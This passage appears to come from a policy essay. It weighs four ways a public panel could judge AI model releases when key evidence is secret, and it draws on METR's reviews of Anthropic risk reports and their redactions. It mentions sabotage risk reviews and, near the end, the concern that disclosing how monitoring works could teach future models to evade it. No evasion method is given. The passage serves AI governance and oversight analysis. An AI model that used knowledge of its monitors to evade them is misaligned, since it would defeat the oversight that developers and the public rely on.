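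*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of one estimate in a company's public and private reports. The public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

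The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but it would fit a speed-up of 1.2 just as well. A judge who had seen both versions could reasonably have rejected the public one under the American test for substitutes, because a member worried about a speed-up of two would want to know how close the company was to that figure. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

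The full evidence also affected another judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Four designs for a panel

A law setting up a panel could clear the members to see all the evidence, give them summaries, appoint a cleared advocate to review the confidential evidence for them, or limit them to questions that don't require it.

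| Design | Trust | Leaks | Selection bias | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the members | Members see the originals, but the public may suspect a panel that officials have vetted | Highest risk, because many people know the secrets | Severe, because vetting excludes some people and deters others | Members must leave out their secret reasons |
| Show them summaries | Everyone depends on whoever writes the summary | Low risk | No more than on other panels | Members can give all their reasons, but these may be mistaken |
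| Appoint a cleared advocate | Everyone depends on the advocate's independence | Low risk, because few people know the secrets | None added among members, but some in the choice of advocate | Members can explain everything except why the advocate advised them as they did |
| Avoid secret questions | Members can check their own evidence, but someone else judges the model | No added risk | No more than on other panels | Complete for the questions the panel answers |

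Requiring members to get security clearances would damage the lottery most. American investigators ask about foreign relatives, debts, drug use and criminal records, and the checks can take many months. Suppose the public is evenly split on releasing a model, and vetting loses 40% of those who would refuse it but only 20% of those who would approve, because those who would refuse tend to distrust the government. The share who would refuse then falls from 50% to 43% of the pool, and the chance that a majority of a random panel of 100 votes to refuse falls from 46% to about 6%. Drawing members from people who already hold clearances would save time, but most of them work for the government, the armed forces or their contractors.

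Organisers could skip the vetting and rely on a secrecy order, as American courts do with jurors. A secrecy order is easier to defend for 12 people hearing one case than for a large panel. If each person independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% for a jury of 12 and 63% for a panel of 100 (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). At the same rate, somebody would almost certainly leak if a new panel of 100 judged each of 20 releases a year. Leaked details about a weapon could help cause the harm the panel was meant to prevent, whereas a leaked training method might only cost a company money.

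Summaries avoid those problems, but they let the author hide bad news among legitimate secrets, so members can't assume the worst about everything a developer leaves out. Suppose 20% of a developer's findings are damaging, and it redacts all of those along with half of the harmless ones. One in three redacted findings is then damaging. Members would see a consistently reassuring document, and if they treated every redaction as an admission, they would be wrong two-thirds of the time.

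A cleared advocate can tell members which way the hidden evidence points, much as Jurkovic and colleagues did about Anthropic's monitoring. To avoid revealing details, the advocate might choose from a few agreed statements, such as "the summary is fair" or "the full evidence makes this safeguard look weaker". The British restriction on talking to the client would also do less harm here. A terrorism suspect knows facts that the advocate needs, such as their whereabouts on a certain day, whereas panel members know nothing about the model that the advocate could not find out. Members could not ask follow-up questions, but they could give the advocate a list of questions in advance.

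METR has already done much of this work without a panel to report to. Anthropic gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The non-public evidence for its review of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, included a version with five extra passages (METR 2026). In the review's summary, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but noted that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An advocate reporting to a panel before a release would not have that kind of evidence.

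Anthropic, the company being reviewed, had too much control over these arrangements. It could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, although it made no redactions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it reviews. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. These ties don't show that METR's findings were wrong, and the October review was unflattering. But members who can't see the evidence must rely almost entirely on the advocate's independence.

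METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the industry-wide report. However, METR did not design this pilot to hold the companies robustly to account. A panel's advocate would need a legal right of access, public funding and a fixed term. The advocate would also need a judge, rather than the developer, to decide what panel members may be told.

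The last design narrows the panel's task so that members don't need secret evidence. They could set a risk limit in advance, or decide what should happen when a developer withholds evidence. But even questions about values can depend on secrets. How much risk to accept for speed depends partly on whether a foreign rival is one month or two years behind, and only intelligence agencies may have a good estimate. Members could answer conditionally, for example by supporting a delay if the rival is at least six months behind. Officials would then decide whether that condition held, using evidence the panel could not check.

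Summaries and an advocate would work best together, backed by the American penalty for withholding a secret that has no fair substitute. The advocate would compare each summary with the original, and a judge would settle disputes over it. If the developer still would not disclose enough, members would treat the claim as unproven. This rule would sometimes block a safe model, because a developer might have strong evidence that its monitoring works but be unable to show it without teaching future models how to evade the monitoring.
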